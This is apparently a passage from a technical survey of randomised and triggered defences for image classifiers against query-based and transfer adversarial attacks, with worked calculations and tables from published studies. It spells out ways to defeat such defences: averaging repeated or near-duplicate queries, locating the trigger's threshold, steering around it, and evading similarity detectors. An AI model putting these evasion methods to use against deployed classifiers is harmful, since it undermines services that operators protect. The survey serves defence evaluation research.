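Chen and colleagues consider this acceptable because decision-based attacks typically need far more queries than score-based ones. The gap is not always large, though. SurFree, a decision-based attack, averages 167 queries per CIFAR-10 picture. An attacker who finds the scores unhelpful can switch to a decision-based attack, and a service that returns only labels has no scores to alter.

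Triggered input noise is still useful here because it can change the label near the decision boundary. An operator who has to return scores could combine the two methods by altering the scores on every query and perturbing the input only when the true confidence is low. Ordinary users would then lose accuracy on hard pictures and get less reliable scores on all of them. No published study appears to have tested this combination.

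## Attackers who know about the defence

Most attackers in the tests so far ran standard software and made no allowance for the defence. Real attackers can adapt, and an operator can't rely on keeping the method secret. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) point out that an attacker may be able to infer from a service's answers which transformation it applies. Khan and colleagues, like Dashtbani and colleagues, therefore assume that the attacker knows how the defence works but not which random numbers it draws.

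Surviving the first round of attacks is weak evidence that a defence is secure. BaRT, a defence that chose at random from 25 kinds of transformation, lasted three years before researchers broke it with an attack designed for it. Fu and colleagues found that simple changes of tactic defeated the leading score-changing defence, and they call for defences that explicitly account for adaptive attackers.

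The evidence on the confidence trigger comes from attacks only partly adapted to it. Zimmer and colleagues used PopSkipJump, which is designed to handle random answers, and SurFree, which isn't. Neither attack exploits the fact that the defence acts on only some inputs.

### Averaging repeated answers

The simplest response to random answers is an averaging attack, also called expectation over transformation. The attacker sends the same picture $k$ times and averages the scores. If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in the average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many queries.

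In the earlier example, a step lowered the margin by 0.01 and the noise gave each answer an error of 0.03, so the attacker misread the step 41% of the time. Averaging $k$ answers for both pictures reduces that chance to

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.01\sqrt{k}}{0.042}\right).$$

The attacker's chance of being wrong is 23% with 10 repeats, 5% with 49 and 1% with 100. The number of repeats needed grows with the square of the noise. If a trigger lets the operator use noise that triples the errors, the attacker needs about 440 repeats instead of 49 to reach 5%.

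Averaging is not always worth the extra queries. Suppose again that half of all proposed steps help and half do equal harm. Without averaging, the margin falls by about 0.0009 per proposed step. With ten repeats it falls by about 0.0027, three times as much progress for ten times the queries. An attacker who can undo mistakes later does better to accept the noise than to average it out.

Repeating a query is more useful when a mistake is hard to undo, as in the halving search. If noise makes a quarter of the labels wrong, four answers are all correct only 32% of the time. Taking a majority vote of nine answers at each point reduces the error rate to 5% and raises the chance of four correct decisions to 82%.

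### What averaging achieved in tests

Dashtbani and colleagues added averaging to the Square attack and ran it against a CIFAR-10 network. They limited the attack to 1,000 steps, so an attacker who averaged ten answers per step could send 10,000 queries. The table shows attack success rates, measured on 2,000 pictures for averages of up to ten answers and on 1,000 pictures for the others. The last column comes from their main test, which allowed 10,000 queries without averaging.

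| Defence | 1 answer | 5 answers | 10 answers | 25 answers | 100 answers | No averaging, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 57% | 77% | 83% | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57% | 67% | 74% | 95% | 85% | 79% |
| Output noise | 57% | 66% | 70% | 87% | 84% | 66% |
| Noise in hidden layers | 59% | 67% | 72% | 85% | 84% | 71% |

Averaging ten answers raised the attack success rate by 26 percentage points against the weaker input noise, 17 against the stronger and 13 against output noise. It also raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 48 to 1,829 against the weaker input noise, from 59 to 2,458 against the stronger and from 56 to 2,380 against output noise.

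Most of this rise seems to come from the extra queries rather than the averaging, because the Square attack did about as well with 10,000 queries and no averaging (last column) as it did with ten repeats. The starting figures of 57% may also be too low, because the same paper elsewhere reports 76% and 65% for unaveraged attacks with 1,000 queries against the two levels of input noise.

Averaging 25 answers seems to have helped. Against noise of 0.02, the attack succeeded on 95% of pictures with averaging and 79% without. With 100 repeats the success rate fell again, probably because 10,000 queries then allow only 100 steps. The jump in success between 10 and 25 repeats is suspiciously large, though, and the successful attacks took about half as many queries at 25 repeats as at 10, so the two tests may have used different settings.

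Qin and colleagues argue that averaging has only a limited effect on input noise, but their measurements support this for only some attacks. The table shows how often attacks failed against noise of 0.02 with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries. ECO, like Square and SignHunter, searches by trial and error.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1 answer | CIFAR-10, 10 answers | ImageNet, 1 answer | ImageNet, 10 answers |
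|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 30% | 12% | 35% | 17% |
| SignHunter | 37% | 19% | 53% | 43% |
| Bandit | 70% | 54% | 60% | 49% |
| NES | 48% | 44% | 76% | 78% |
| ECO | 72% | 79% | 67% | 69% |

Averaging more than halved the Square attack's failures without any extra queries, but it did little for NES, which already averages over many directions before each move. Even with ten times the budget, ten repeats reduced the NES failure rate on CIFAR-10 only from 48% to 34%. In the supplement's measurements, taking steps ten times as large, with no averaging, reduced it from 48% to 6%. Attackers who know about the noise should therefore adjust their step size before repeating queries.

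The theoretical argument that averaging has a limited effect is weak. Qin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the attacker's distance from convergence, and part of that bound remains however many answers the attacker averages. But an attacker who averages enough answers learns the exact value of a smoothed margin, which is the true margin averaged over the defender's noise. This smoothed margin is no steeper than the original, so their first theorem applies to it with the noise set to zero and gives the same bound as for an undefended classifier. The leftover term comes from the method of proof and doesn't show that any protection remains.

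Khan and colleagues make a different argument for adding noise to the scores. Their attackers work with logarithms of the probabilities, and averaging the logarithms of noisy numbers gives a biased result. For a probability $p$ and noise of size $\sigma$, the average is too low by about $\sigma^2/(2p^2)$, which is 0.125 when $p=0.2$ and $\sigma=0.1$. In their tests, output noise still greatly reduced the success of query-based attackers who averaged answers and took twice as many steps, but an attacker with full access to the network overcame the noise by averaging a few samples. An attacker can also reduce the bias from 0.125 to 0.005 by averaging 25 probabilities before taking the logarithm.

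### A search designed for unreliable labels

Repeating every query equally often is wasteful, because one label is usually enough far from the decision boundary. Close to the boundary, where noise might make 45% of labels wrong, a majority vote needs about 270 labels to be right 95% of the time. PopSkipJump avoids the waste by measuring the noise as it runs and sending only as many queries as each stage needs.

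It replaces the halving search with a statistical fit. Let $t$ be the position on the line between the bird and the cat. *PopSkipJump* assumes that the chance of getting the label "cat" follows the curve

$$p(t) = \eta + \frac{1-2\eta}{1+e^{-4s(t-c)}}.$$

Here $c$ is the position of the boundary, $s$ is the steepness of the curve and $\eta$ is the share of labels that come back wrong even far from the boundary. Each round of the attack then has four stages:

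1. The attacker starts with a range of possible values for $c$, $s$ and $\eta$, and queries the point whose label should reveal the most about them.
2. The label makes some values more plausible and others less so. The attacker updates the estimates and picks the next point. An unexpected label shifts the estimates but does not rule out half of the line for good.
3. From the estimates, the attacker calculates how many labels the next stage needs to find a direction as accurately as HopSkipJump would on a classifier without noise. The search along the line stops when another query there would save less than one query in the next stage.
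4. The attacker queries that many random variations around the boundary point, estimates a direction from the labels and takes a step.

In the third stage, when the curve is steep, the number of labels the attacker needs is proportional to $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. An error rate of 5% raises this number by only 23%, while 25% makes it four times as large and 45% makes it 100 times as large. Randomness therefore protects much better when it makes labels almost useless than when it makes them moderately unreliable.

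A test on MNIST digits compared PopSkipJump with simple voting. When 5% of labels were wrong, HopSkipJump's adversarial examples ended up almost four times as far from the original image as they did without noise. Voting over three answers nearly restored the noise-free distance but took about three times as many queries. PopSkipJump restored it completely with about a third more queries than plain HopSkipJump. With 10% of labels wrong, voting left the distance at about double the noise-free level, while PopSkipJump still matched that level.

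*PopSkipJump* concludes that random defences, including Gaussian noise and random cropping, offer almost no extra robustness against decision-based attacks. That conclusion doesn't take the query budget into account, and the attack may need a million queries when the noise is strong. The researchers also used the classifier's true probabilities to move each final picture exactly onto the boundary before measuring its distance, which a real attacker could not do. When Zimmer and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries, randomness still gave some protection.

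The curve only approximates a triggered classifier, which gives exact labels outside the low-confidence strip and random ones inside it. The chance of getting "cat" may therefore jump at the edges of the strip. An attacker who knew about the trigger could fit the positions of the two edges along with the other unknowns, but there are no published results for such an attack.

### Steering around the trigger

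An attacker who could avoid setting off the trigger would not need averaging. A score-based attacker can see the classifier's confidence and change the query before the confidence falls to the threshold, but a decision-based attacker can't see it.

The attacker still has to get past the decision boundary, where confidence is always low, but doesn't have to stop there. With two classes and a threshold of 0.8, the trigger fires whenever the gap between the two logits is less than $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.39$ in either direction. An attacker could cross this strip in one jump:

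1. Stay at a point where the classifier is 95% sure of the correct class. The logit gap there is 2.94, and the scores are exact.
2. Try many small changes, one at a time, and note which ones reduce the gap.
3. Apply enough of them at once to take the gap from 2.94 to below −1.39. If each change reduces it by 0.1 and the effects add up, this takes 44 changes.

The classifier gives the resulting picture the wrong label with a confidence above 80%, so the service returns that label without perturbing the picture. Only the last query has to get a wrong label with such high confidence, and a failed attempt does little harm to the attack because the attacker can return to the starting point and try another combination.

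Nobody seems to have published a test of this attack, and it could fail in several ways. The effects of small changes may not add up over such a distance, and the combined changes must stay within the distortion limit. Crossing the whole strip takes more distortion than stopping just past the boundary, so the trigger would still stop attacks that can get only just past the boundary within that limit. The operator could also round the scores to whole percentages. This would make small changes hard to detect, because at 95% confidence a change of 0.1 in the logit gap moves the probability by about half a percentage point.

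A confidence trigger never fires if a single step of the attack moves the classifier from a confident correct answer to a confident wrong one. The Square attack may already make such jumps by accident, which would fit its quick successes against the score-changing defences.

### How varying answers give the trigger away

Under always-on noise, every picture gets slightly different scores each time, so an attacker learns little from variation alone. A triggered defence varies its answers only when the trigger fires. If the service returns precise scores, an attacker can send a picture twice to learn whether the classifier's confidence is below the threshold, because the scores differ only when it is.

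The test takes more repeats if the service returns only labels, because noise doesn't always change the label. If the noise changes it 25% of the time, ten repeats have a 94% chance of producing at least two different labels. If it changes the label only 5% of the time, the attacker needs 45 repeats for a 90% chance of seeing a difference. Response times may also reveal that the trigger has fired, since the service then runs the classifier a second time.

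An attacker could use this information to search along the edge of the strip instead of the decision boundary. Pictures beyond the edge on the bird's side are always labelled "bird". The attacker can divide pictures into those that are reliably "bird" and those that aren't, and run an ordinary decision-based attack on that distinction. If the classifier returns precise scores, two queries are enough to tell which group a picture belongs to, so the search needs about twice as many queries as an ordinary attack, and the noise barely affects it. The search ends with a picture that the classifier labels just confidently enough to avoid the trigger.

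This argument is based on how the defence works, not on experiments, and it is less convincing for services that return only labels. Near the edge of the strip, the classifier is still fairly sure of its answer, so weak noise rarely changes the label and the edge is hard to find. Stronger noise disrupts searches inside the strip more but makes the edge easier to find. The search also has to end at the far edge of the strip, which again takes more distortion than reaching the decision boundary.

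The operator could make the threshold harder to locate by drawing a new one for each query, say between 0.7 and 0.9. The attacker would then need repeated queries to estimate how often the trigger fires at each point. If the operator added very weak noise to the scores above the threshold, the attacker could no longer detect the trigger by comparing two answers, but a few more repeats would show whether the scores vary a little or a lot.

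Repeated queries can set off a similarity trigger, so combining the two triggers would make both averaging and searching for the edge riskier for the attacker.

### Noise fixed by a secret key

If the noise were calculated from the picture and a secret key, identical files would always get the same answer, and attackers could not average out the noise by simply resubmitting a file. *ADS-C*, which defends against people who copy classifiers, takes a similar approach. Its perturbation is fixed for each input, so repeated queries reveal nothing new. The drawback is that a fixed set of inputs always gets the wrong label.

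An attacker making adversarial examples can get around a key because the pictures don't need to be identical. Changing one pixel value by one brightness step makes a new file, and the key then produces completely new noise. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the attacker can make thousands of practically identical copies and average the classifier's answers. These copies are almost as good as exact repeats, because each differs from the original by a Euclidean distance of about 0.004, while noise of 0.05 typically moves a picture by about 2.8.

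The operator could round the pixel values before calculating the noise, so that near-duplicates share it. But then the attacker's comparisons become clean again. If the same noise $v$ applies to both pictures, the attacker measures

$$L(x+\mu u+\nu v) - L(x+\nu v),$$

which is the exact effect of the step at a slightly shifted point. The noise no longer hides the slope. It only moves the place where the attacker measures it, and the slope there is probably similar.

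An attacker can average out noise that changes with every small alteration to the input, but noise that stays the same across a neighbourhood of similar inputs does little to disrupt the search for an adversarial example. Sharing noise only within very small neighbourhoods would not solve this, because the attacker could average over several of them. If the noise is fixed for each input, an adversarial example that works once will also work every time the attacker submits the same file.

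A key doesn't hide the trigger either. Nearly identical pictures get nearly identical scores above the threshold, but below it their scores jump about because each picture gets different noise. The attacker can look for these jumps instead of for differences between exact repeats. No experiment has tested any of this on triggered defences, but the averaging attack on near-duplicates takes so little extra work that an operator should expect it.

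### Too little randomness, or too much tolerance

Gao and colleagues studied random defences against attackers with full access to the classifier and found that many of these defences contain too little randomness to stop even standard attacks. They attacked five defences that earlier researchers had broken by averaging over random samples, but did so without averaging. The attacks still succeeded on 96% to 100% of pictures. Against the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues, the original attack had averaged 30 samples at each of 1,000 steps. The new one took 200 steps with one sample each, and it also succeeded every time.

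Averaging was unnecessary because an attacker who takes many small steps meets fresh randomness at each one, and the errors largely cancel. This fits the calculation in which ten repeats made slower progress per query than moving on. Averaging helped only when the noise was very strong. With Gaussian noise of 0.5, five times the strongest that Zimmer and colleagues used with their trigger, the attack succeeded on 34.8% of pictures with 1,000 single-sample steps and on 40.3% with 100 steps of ten samples each.

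These attackers could compute gradients directly, so the results do not carry over unchanged to attackers who can only send queries. Gao and colleagues say that random defences make attacks harder when the attacker knows little about the transformations and can send only a few queries.

The second problem arises when the operator trains the classifier to cope with the randomness. A classifier that gives the same answer whatever the noise does is accurate for ordinary users, but its answers are then no more confusing for an attacker than those of an undefended classifier. Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off in a simple model. An input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier looks only at its sign. The defence adds a random number that averages 1. If that number has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move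 the input by 0.5, their formulas give the following results:

| Classifier | Right without an attack | Right under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random shift added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Retrained to expect the shift | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The last column shows robust accuracy as the researchers define it. It rises when the defence is added and falls back as retraining and voting restore normal accuracy. The middle column is more discouraging, because it shows that the defence lowers the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. The defence appears to help only because the last column leaves out inputs that the defended classifier gets wrong even without an attack.

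Experiments on a ten-class subset of ImageNet showed the same trade-off. After the researchers fine-tuned a network on images altered by up to six of BaRT's transformations, its accuracy rose above 90%, but attacks succeeded almost every time. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks nearly always failed before fine-tuning and succeeded much more often afterwards.

The success that Qin and colleagues had when they trained a classifier on noisy pictures does not necessarily contradict this, because they also increased the noise from 0.02 to 0.05 and their attackers could only send queries. Training let the classifier tolerate the stronger noise, which provided the protection. The trade-off suggests that, at a fixed noise level, training should make the noise less of an obstacle to attackers.

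Gao and colleagues suggest that future defences should make the classifier sensitive to randomness only on adversarial inputs. A trigger is meant to do this, since it lets the operator use disruptive noise without training the classifier to tolerate it.

However, the same trade-off should apply inside the triggered region, although nobody appears to have measured it there. The defence treats a user's blurred photograph and an attacker's query alike if the classifier is equally unsure of both. Noise strong enough to confuse the attacker will also change the label of many blurred photographs. If the operator fine-tunes the classifier to label noisy, low-confidence pictures consistently, both the attacker and the users with blurred photographs get better answers. Taking a majority vote over several noisy copies of each picture has the same effect, because the service then averages out the noise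 in a single query, which the attacker would otherwise need several queries to do.

The trade-off matters less when the trigger is meant to catch finished adversarial examples, as in GRED. The perturbation is then supposed to restore the correct label, so it helps if the classifier copes well with it. An operator who also wants to disrupt searches needs the same classifier to cope badly with the perturbation.

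## Attacks prepared on another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker searches for adversarial examples on a surrogate model, computing exact gradients and discarding failed attempts. The target may receive only the finished example. This undercuts the first premise of triggered randomisation, because there may be no probing to set off the trigger.

### Why examples work across models

Models trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features, so a change that misleads one often pushes another in the same direction. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. If the attacker moves a picture a short distance $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's training penalty $\ell_t$ rises by about

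$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla \ell_t\|\cos\theta.$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$ with the target's gradient. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with it, a step along the surrogate's gradient does about 11 times as much damage as random noise of the same size. The attacker then needs five times as much distortion as someone with direct access to the target, which is often still within the permitted limit. In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) fooled a standard CIFAR-10 network directly with an average Euclidean change of only 0.17. Five times that is 0.85, well within the limit of 3 that Zimmer and colleagues allowed.

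Adversarial examples prepared on one model often fail on another. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prepared examples on one ImageNet network and tested them on three others, using only pictures that all the networks had labelled correctly. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, the standard gradient attack PGD fooled the other networks 2.8% of the time on average, and the best of seven methods fooled them 14.3% of the time. At 16/255, these rates rose to 6.2% and 71.9%. Making the networks give one particular wrong label was much harder, and the best method succeeded only 11.7% of the time at the larger limit.

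The choice of surrogate also matters. At 16/255, PGD examples prepared on an adversarially trained network fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time.

### Whether the triggers fire

A confidence trigger fires on a transferred example only if the target model classifies it with low confidence. The attacker can make this less likely by pushing the example further past the decision boundary. In the C&W attack, $K$ sets how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the others on the surrogate. With two classes, $K=0$ gives a confidence of about 50% and $K=5$ gives 99.3%. Ge and colleagues used values up to 100 on CIFAR-10, which increased the distortion.

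An adversarial example that the surrogate classifies with high confidence may get low confidence from the target. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a related test on models that answer questions about images. The attack altered images to stop a model's confidence from separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, it lowered the score by 0.44 to 0.76 on the model it was prepared for, but by at most 0.05 on any other. The target will therefore classify some transferred examples with low confidence, but no published study appears to have measured how many.

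A similarity trigger has nothing to compare an adversarial example with unless somebody has already sent the classifier the original image. Even then, a detector like Blacklight would probably miss the match. If an attacker changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness steps, about 16% of the values move to a different 50-step bin. A window of 20 values then stays unchanged with probability $0.84^{20} \approx 0.03$, so one or two of the 50 hashes would match, but Blacklight requires more than 25.

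An unfamiliarity trigger would usually not fire either, but a detector of manipulation is more likely to. Ge and colleagues found that MagNet, which measures how well a network can reconstruct a picture, often resisted examples prepared against other defences but was vulnerable to those prepared on surrogates that also used MagNet.

### Whether randomising undoes the attack

If the trigger fires, the random perturbation still has to restore the correct label. The classic evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who randomly resized and padded every picture. Their attackers all prepared examples on the same network they were attacking and differed only in what they knew about the randomness. The table shows accuracy for one ImageNet network, Inception-v3. FGSM takes a single large step, which here changes each pixel value by 10 brightness levels.

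| Attack | No randomisation | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker prepares for one layout | Attacker prepares for 21 layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33% | 52% | 52% | 33% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98% | 98% | 81% |
| C&W | 0% | 97% | 97% | 63% |

When the attacker did not know about the defence, resizing almost completely undid the DeepFool and C&W attacks. Their adversarial examples lie just past the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance moves them back. Enlarging the image by a single pixel worked nearly as well. FGSM examples are cruder but transfer better, and randomisation corrected far fewer of them.

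This is a problem for a confidence trigger, because it is most likely to catch examples just past the decision boundary, which are also the easiest to undo and the least likely to transfer.

Xie and colleagues also entered their defence in a 2017 contest to label pictures altered by 156 attacks. It scored 0.924 and came second of 107, while an adversarially trained network without the randomisation scored 0.773. However, the contest version averaged its predictions over 30 random layouts and sometimes flipped the picture, so random resizing alone may not explain the whole gain.

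Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, also studied attackers with partial knowledge, who had the full network but did not know about the defence. The defence changed each pixel value by a random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction, and could then apply a filter, such as a median filter. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with 100 examples for each of nine attacks.

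| Defence | All attacks | FGSM only | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 1% | 70% |
| Noise | 68% | 35% | 64% |
| Median filter | 68% | 22% | 65% |
| Noise and median filter | 66% | 53% | 57% |

The median filter involves no randomness, yet on average it did as well as the noise. Unpredictable answers disrupt an attacker who is still searching for an adversarial example, but stopping a finished one only requires a change the attacker did not expect. Combining the filter with the noise helped against FGSM but lowered accuracy for ordinary users by 13 points.

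Randomness has a drawback here because the attacker can send the same example again. If noise restores the correct label of a particular picture 80% of the time, the chance that it does so ten times in a row is 11%. *FlowPure* therefore reports accuracy in the worst of ten resubmissions as well as on average. A similarity trigger would detect exact repeats, but a confidence trigger would not.

Stronger cleaning may not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues prepared adversarial examples using one diffusion purifier and tested them on eight other cleaning methods, including JPEG compression, Gaussian noise with a filter, and several diffusion purifiers. The examples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with changes of at most 4/255. They warn that randomly switching between purifiers may therefore give little protection. All the systems used the same classifier, so the attacker effectively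 knew the classifier and only had to guess the cleaning method.

### Preparing examples to survive randomness

An attacker who expects random changes can include them in the preparation. Instead of raising the surrogate's penalty $\ell_s$ on one exact picture, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that raises the average penalty over many random transformations $R$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[\ell_s(R(x_0+\delta))\big].$$

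A perturbation that works across many sizes and positions scores better on this average than one that works only when every pixel is in one exact place. The defender's random choice is then just one more variation. In the last column of Xie and colleagues' results, where attackers tried to fool 21 layouts at once on a sample of 500 pictures, the defended network's accuracy under C&W fell from 97% to 63%.

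The same technique improves transfer between models, because it keeps the perturbation from depending too much on details specific to the surrogate. The Diverse Input attack applies random resizing and padding while preparing the perturbation, which is essentially the method Xie and colleagues used as a defence. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) proposes a version for face recognition that averages over crops from different face detectors and several ways of resizing the image.

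Random resizing has done much worse in more recent tests than in the original ones. In *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) attacked networks for 100 ImageNet classes with ten transfer methods, limiting perturbations to 8/255. Average accuracy was 39.1% with no defence and 40.4% with random resizing and padding. Under the Diverse Input attack, the defence raised accuracy from 32.4% to 32.9%. Resizing helped more on CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy under attack from 15% to about 46%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 86%.

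Even the small gain on ImageNet may be misleading, because the averages appear to include cases in which the surrogate and the target were the same network. In a second test by Yu and colleagues, the undefended accuracies are almost a fifth higher on ImageNet, where they used six networks, and about a quarter higher on CIFAR-10, where they used five. Leaving out the same-network cases would raise the averages by almost exactly these amounts. Random resizing should help most in the same-network cases, so on ImageNet it may have done nothing for examples made on a different network.

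Attackers can also use several surrogates. Ge and colleagues trained 16 networks for each of nine defences, giving each network a random half of the training data. They compared three strategies:

1. Prepare each example on one surrogate.
2. Prepare it to fool eight surrogates at once.
3. Prepare it on eight surrogates, then keep it only if it also fools at least five of seven others that played no part in preparing it.

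Using eight surrogates made examples significantly more likely to transfer at the same distortion, and checking them on the other seven raised the transfer rate further. Fooling eight standard CIFAR-10 networks took an average distortion of 0.25, compared with 0.17 for one. Ge and colleagues' defence, Random Spiking, replaces some of a network's internal values with noise during training so that surrogates resemble the target less. It resisted these attacks better than most of the alternatives, especially when combined with adversarial training.

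An attacker who knows about a confidence trigger could adapt the checking step by adding such a trigger to the validation networks and keeping only the examples that those networks mislabel with high confidence. The operator can't see the rejected examples because they stay on the attacker's computer.

An attacker who fully knows the defence can still prepare an attack, but more slowly. Sharad and colleagues attacked their own defence with full knowledge of it, using a filter that reduces the number of colours. They needed about 45 steps to raise the network's confidence in the attacker's chosen label to 60% with noise of up to 0.1, and about 140 steps with twice as much noise. For a transfer attack, these extra steps only add computing time.

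### What a trigger might contribute

Suppose a share $S$ of transferred examples fools the undefended target. The trigger fires on a share $t$ of these, and randomising restores the correct label on a share $r$ of the ones that set it off. Randomisation can also do harm. Some examples fail to fool the target but leave it unsure, so they set off the trigger too, and noise may then tip them over to a wrong label. If the trigger fires on a share $t'$ of the failed examples and noise spoils a share $q$ of those, the attack success rate becomes

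$$S(1-tr) + (1-S)\,t'q.$$

With $S=40\%$, $t=t'=30\%$, $r=50\%$ and $q=20\%$, the first term is 34% and the second is 3.6%, so the defence would lower the success rate only from 40% to about 38%. These inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows that a trigger that fires on few successful examples can't help much, and that part of its benefit may be lost.

No measurements are available of how triggered randomisation performs against transfer attacks, which are prepared on another model. Zimmer and colleagues tested only query-based attacks and discussed transfer attacks only as related work, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have filled the gap. The closest evidence is from GRED, which corrected most of the finished adversarial examples it flagged, but the attackers had prepared those examples on the target classifier itself.

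### A fixed pattern instead of a suspicion test

The defence that Yu and colleagues propose is called trigger activation, but its "trigger" is not a test of whether an input is suspicious. It is a fixed pattern $\tau$ that the defender adds to every picture. They train the network $f$ to label pictures correctly when they contain the pattern and to give every class the same probability when they don't:

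$$\mathcal{L}(f(x+\tau),\,y) + \text{KL}\big(f(x),\,U\big).$$

The first term is the usual training loss, and the second measures how far the model's output on an image without the pattern is from the uniform distribution $U$. The service then answers every query, whether from an ordinary user or an attacker, with the deterministic output $f(x+\tau)$.

Yu and colleagues explain the protection as follows. Removing the pattern is a very fast way to confuse this network, because it takes the network from a correct answer to a uniform one. Most of the network's sensitivity should therefore lie along $-\tau$. A perturbation prepared on an ordinary surrogate probably points elsewhere, so it does less damage. If the penalty changes in a straight line between $x$ and $x+\tau$, they calculate that a transferred perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can raise the average penalty by at most

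$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_t}\log C,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the size of the pattern and $C$ is the number of classes. With ten classes and a pattern eight times as large as the perturbation, this is 0.29, roughly the penalty for giving the correct class a probability of 75%.

Besides relying on the straight-line assumption, the proof multiplies the perturbation by the average gradient over all pictures, which is valid only if every picture gets the same perturbation. Real attackers compute a different perturbation for each picture, so the measured results are better evidence than the proof.

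In the best version, the defender learns the pattern along with the network. The table gives clean accuracy followed by average accuracy under transfer attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94%, 15% | 74%, 15% | 81%, 39% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 83%, 82% | 55%, 54% | 57%, 56% |
| DiffPure | 89%, 86% | 48%, 43% | 76%, 66% |
| Learned pattern | 92%, 84% | 69%, 57% | 77%, 66% |

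The pattern lowers accuracy for ordinary users by two to five points and adds almost no time per query. DiffPure did poorly on CIFAR-100 partly because it used a purifier that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10.

The advantage shrinks when attackers train their surrogates in the same way. On ImageNet, under the four attacks used in both tests, the learned pattern's lead over no defence fell from 25 points to 9. Part of the drop comes from the undefended baseline, which no longer seems to include same-network attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the learned pattern was 62%, compared with 67% for adversarial training. A fixed pattern would also not disrupt query-based attacks, because the classifier would still give the same answer each time it received the same input.

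Some researchers use a secret key to make the target differ from any surrogate. In *Using Randomness to Defend Against Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision*, Ge reduces a picture's colours and encrypts its pixels before classification. This significantly improved resistance to transfer but slightly reduced accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also applies encryption before classification and reports a significant reduction in transfer. It argues that attackers can often guess ordinary preprocessing because there are only a few common choices.

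### Finishing with a few queries

A transferred example that narrowly fails is still a good starting point for probing. Suppose the target gives the correct class 60% and the attacker's class 40%, and a confidence trigger has a threshold of 0.8. To get a wrong label that the noise no longer affects, the attacker has to move these to 20% and 80%, which lowers the margin from 0.2 to −0.6.

Every query along the way sets off the trigger, so the noise's effect on the attack depends on the size of the attacker's steps. An attacker without a surrogate might try random steps that lower or raise the margin by 0.01 with equal probability. An attacker with a good surrogate could follow the surrogate's gradient and lower the margin by perhaps 0.1 at a time. The table gives estimates of how many steps each attacker has to try if they keep only the steps that appear to help.

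| Error in each answer | Random steps of 0.01 | Surrogate-guided steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 8 |
| 0.03 | 890 | 8 |
| 0.09 | 2,600 | 10 |

Noise that makes a random search 16 times as long adds only two steps to a search guided by a surrogate model. This estimate assumes that the surrogate always gives the right direction. If the surrogate is a poor match for the target model, the attacker will need more steps and the noise will matter more.

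The defence disrupts attackers more easily when they see only labels. These attackers can skip much of the early search by starting from a transferred example instead of an unrelated photograph. But if the example is too distorted to count as a success, they still have to move it closer to the original along the decision boundary, where the trigger fires and labels are unreliable.

An attacker can also prepare ten different examples from the same picture and send them all. If each had an independent 14.3% chance of success, the highest rate that Wang and colleagues measured at 4/255, at least one would work 79% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because every attempt fails on some pictures. A similarity trigger could detect the later attempts if they resembled the first closely enough, but Query Provenance Analysis needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, twice as many as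 this attack uses.
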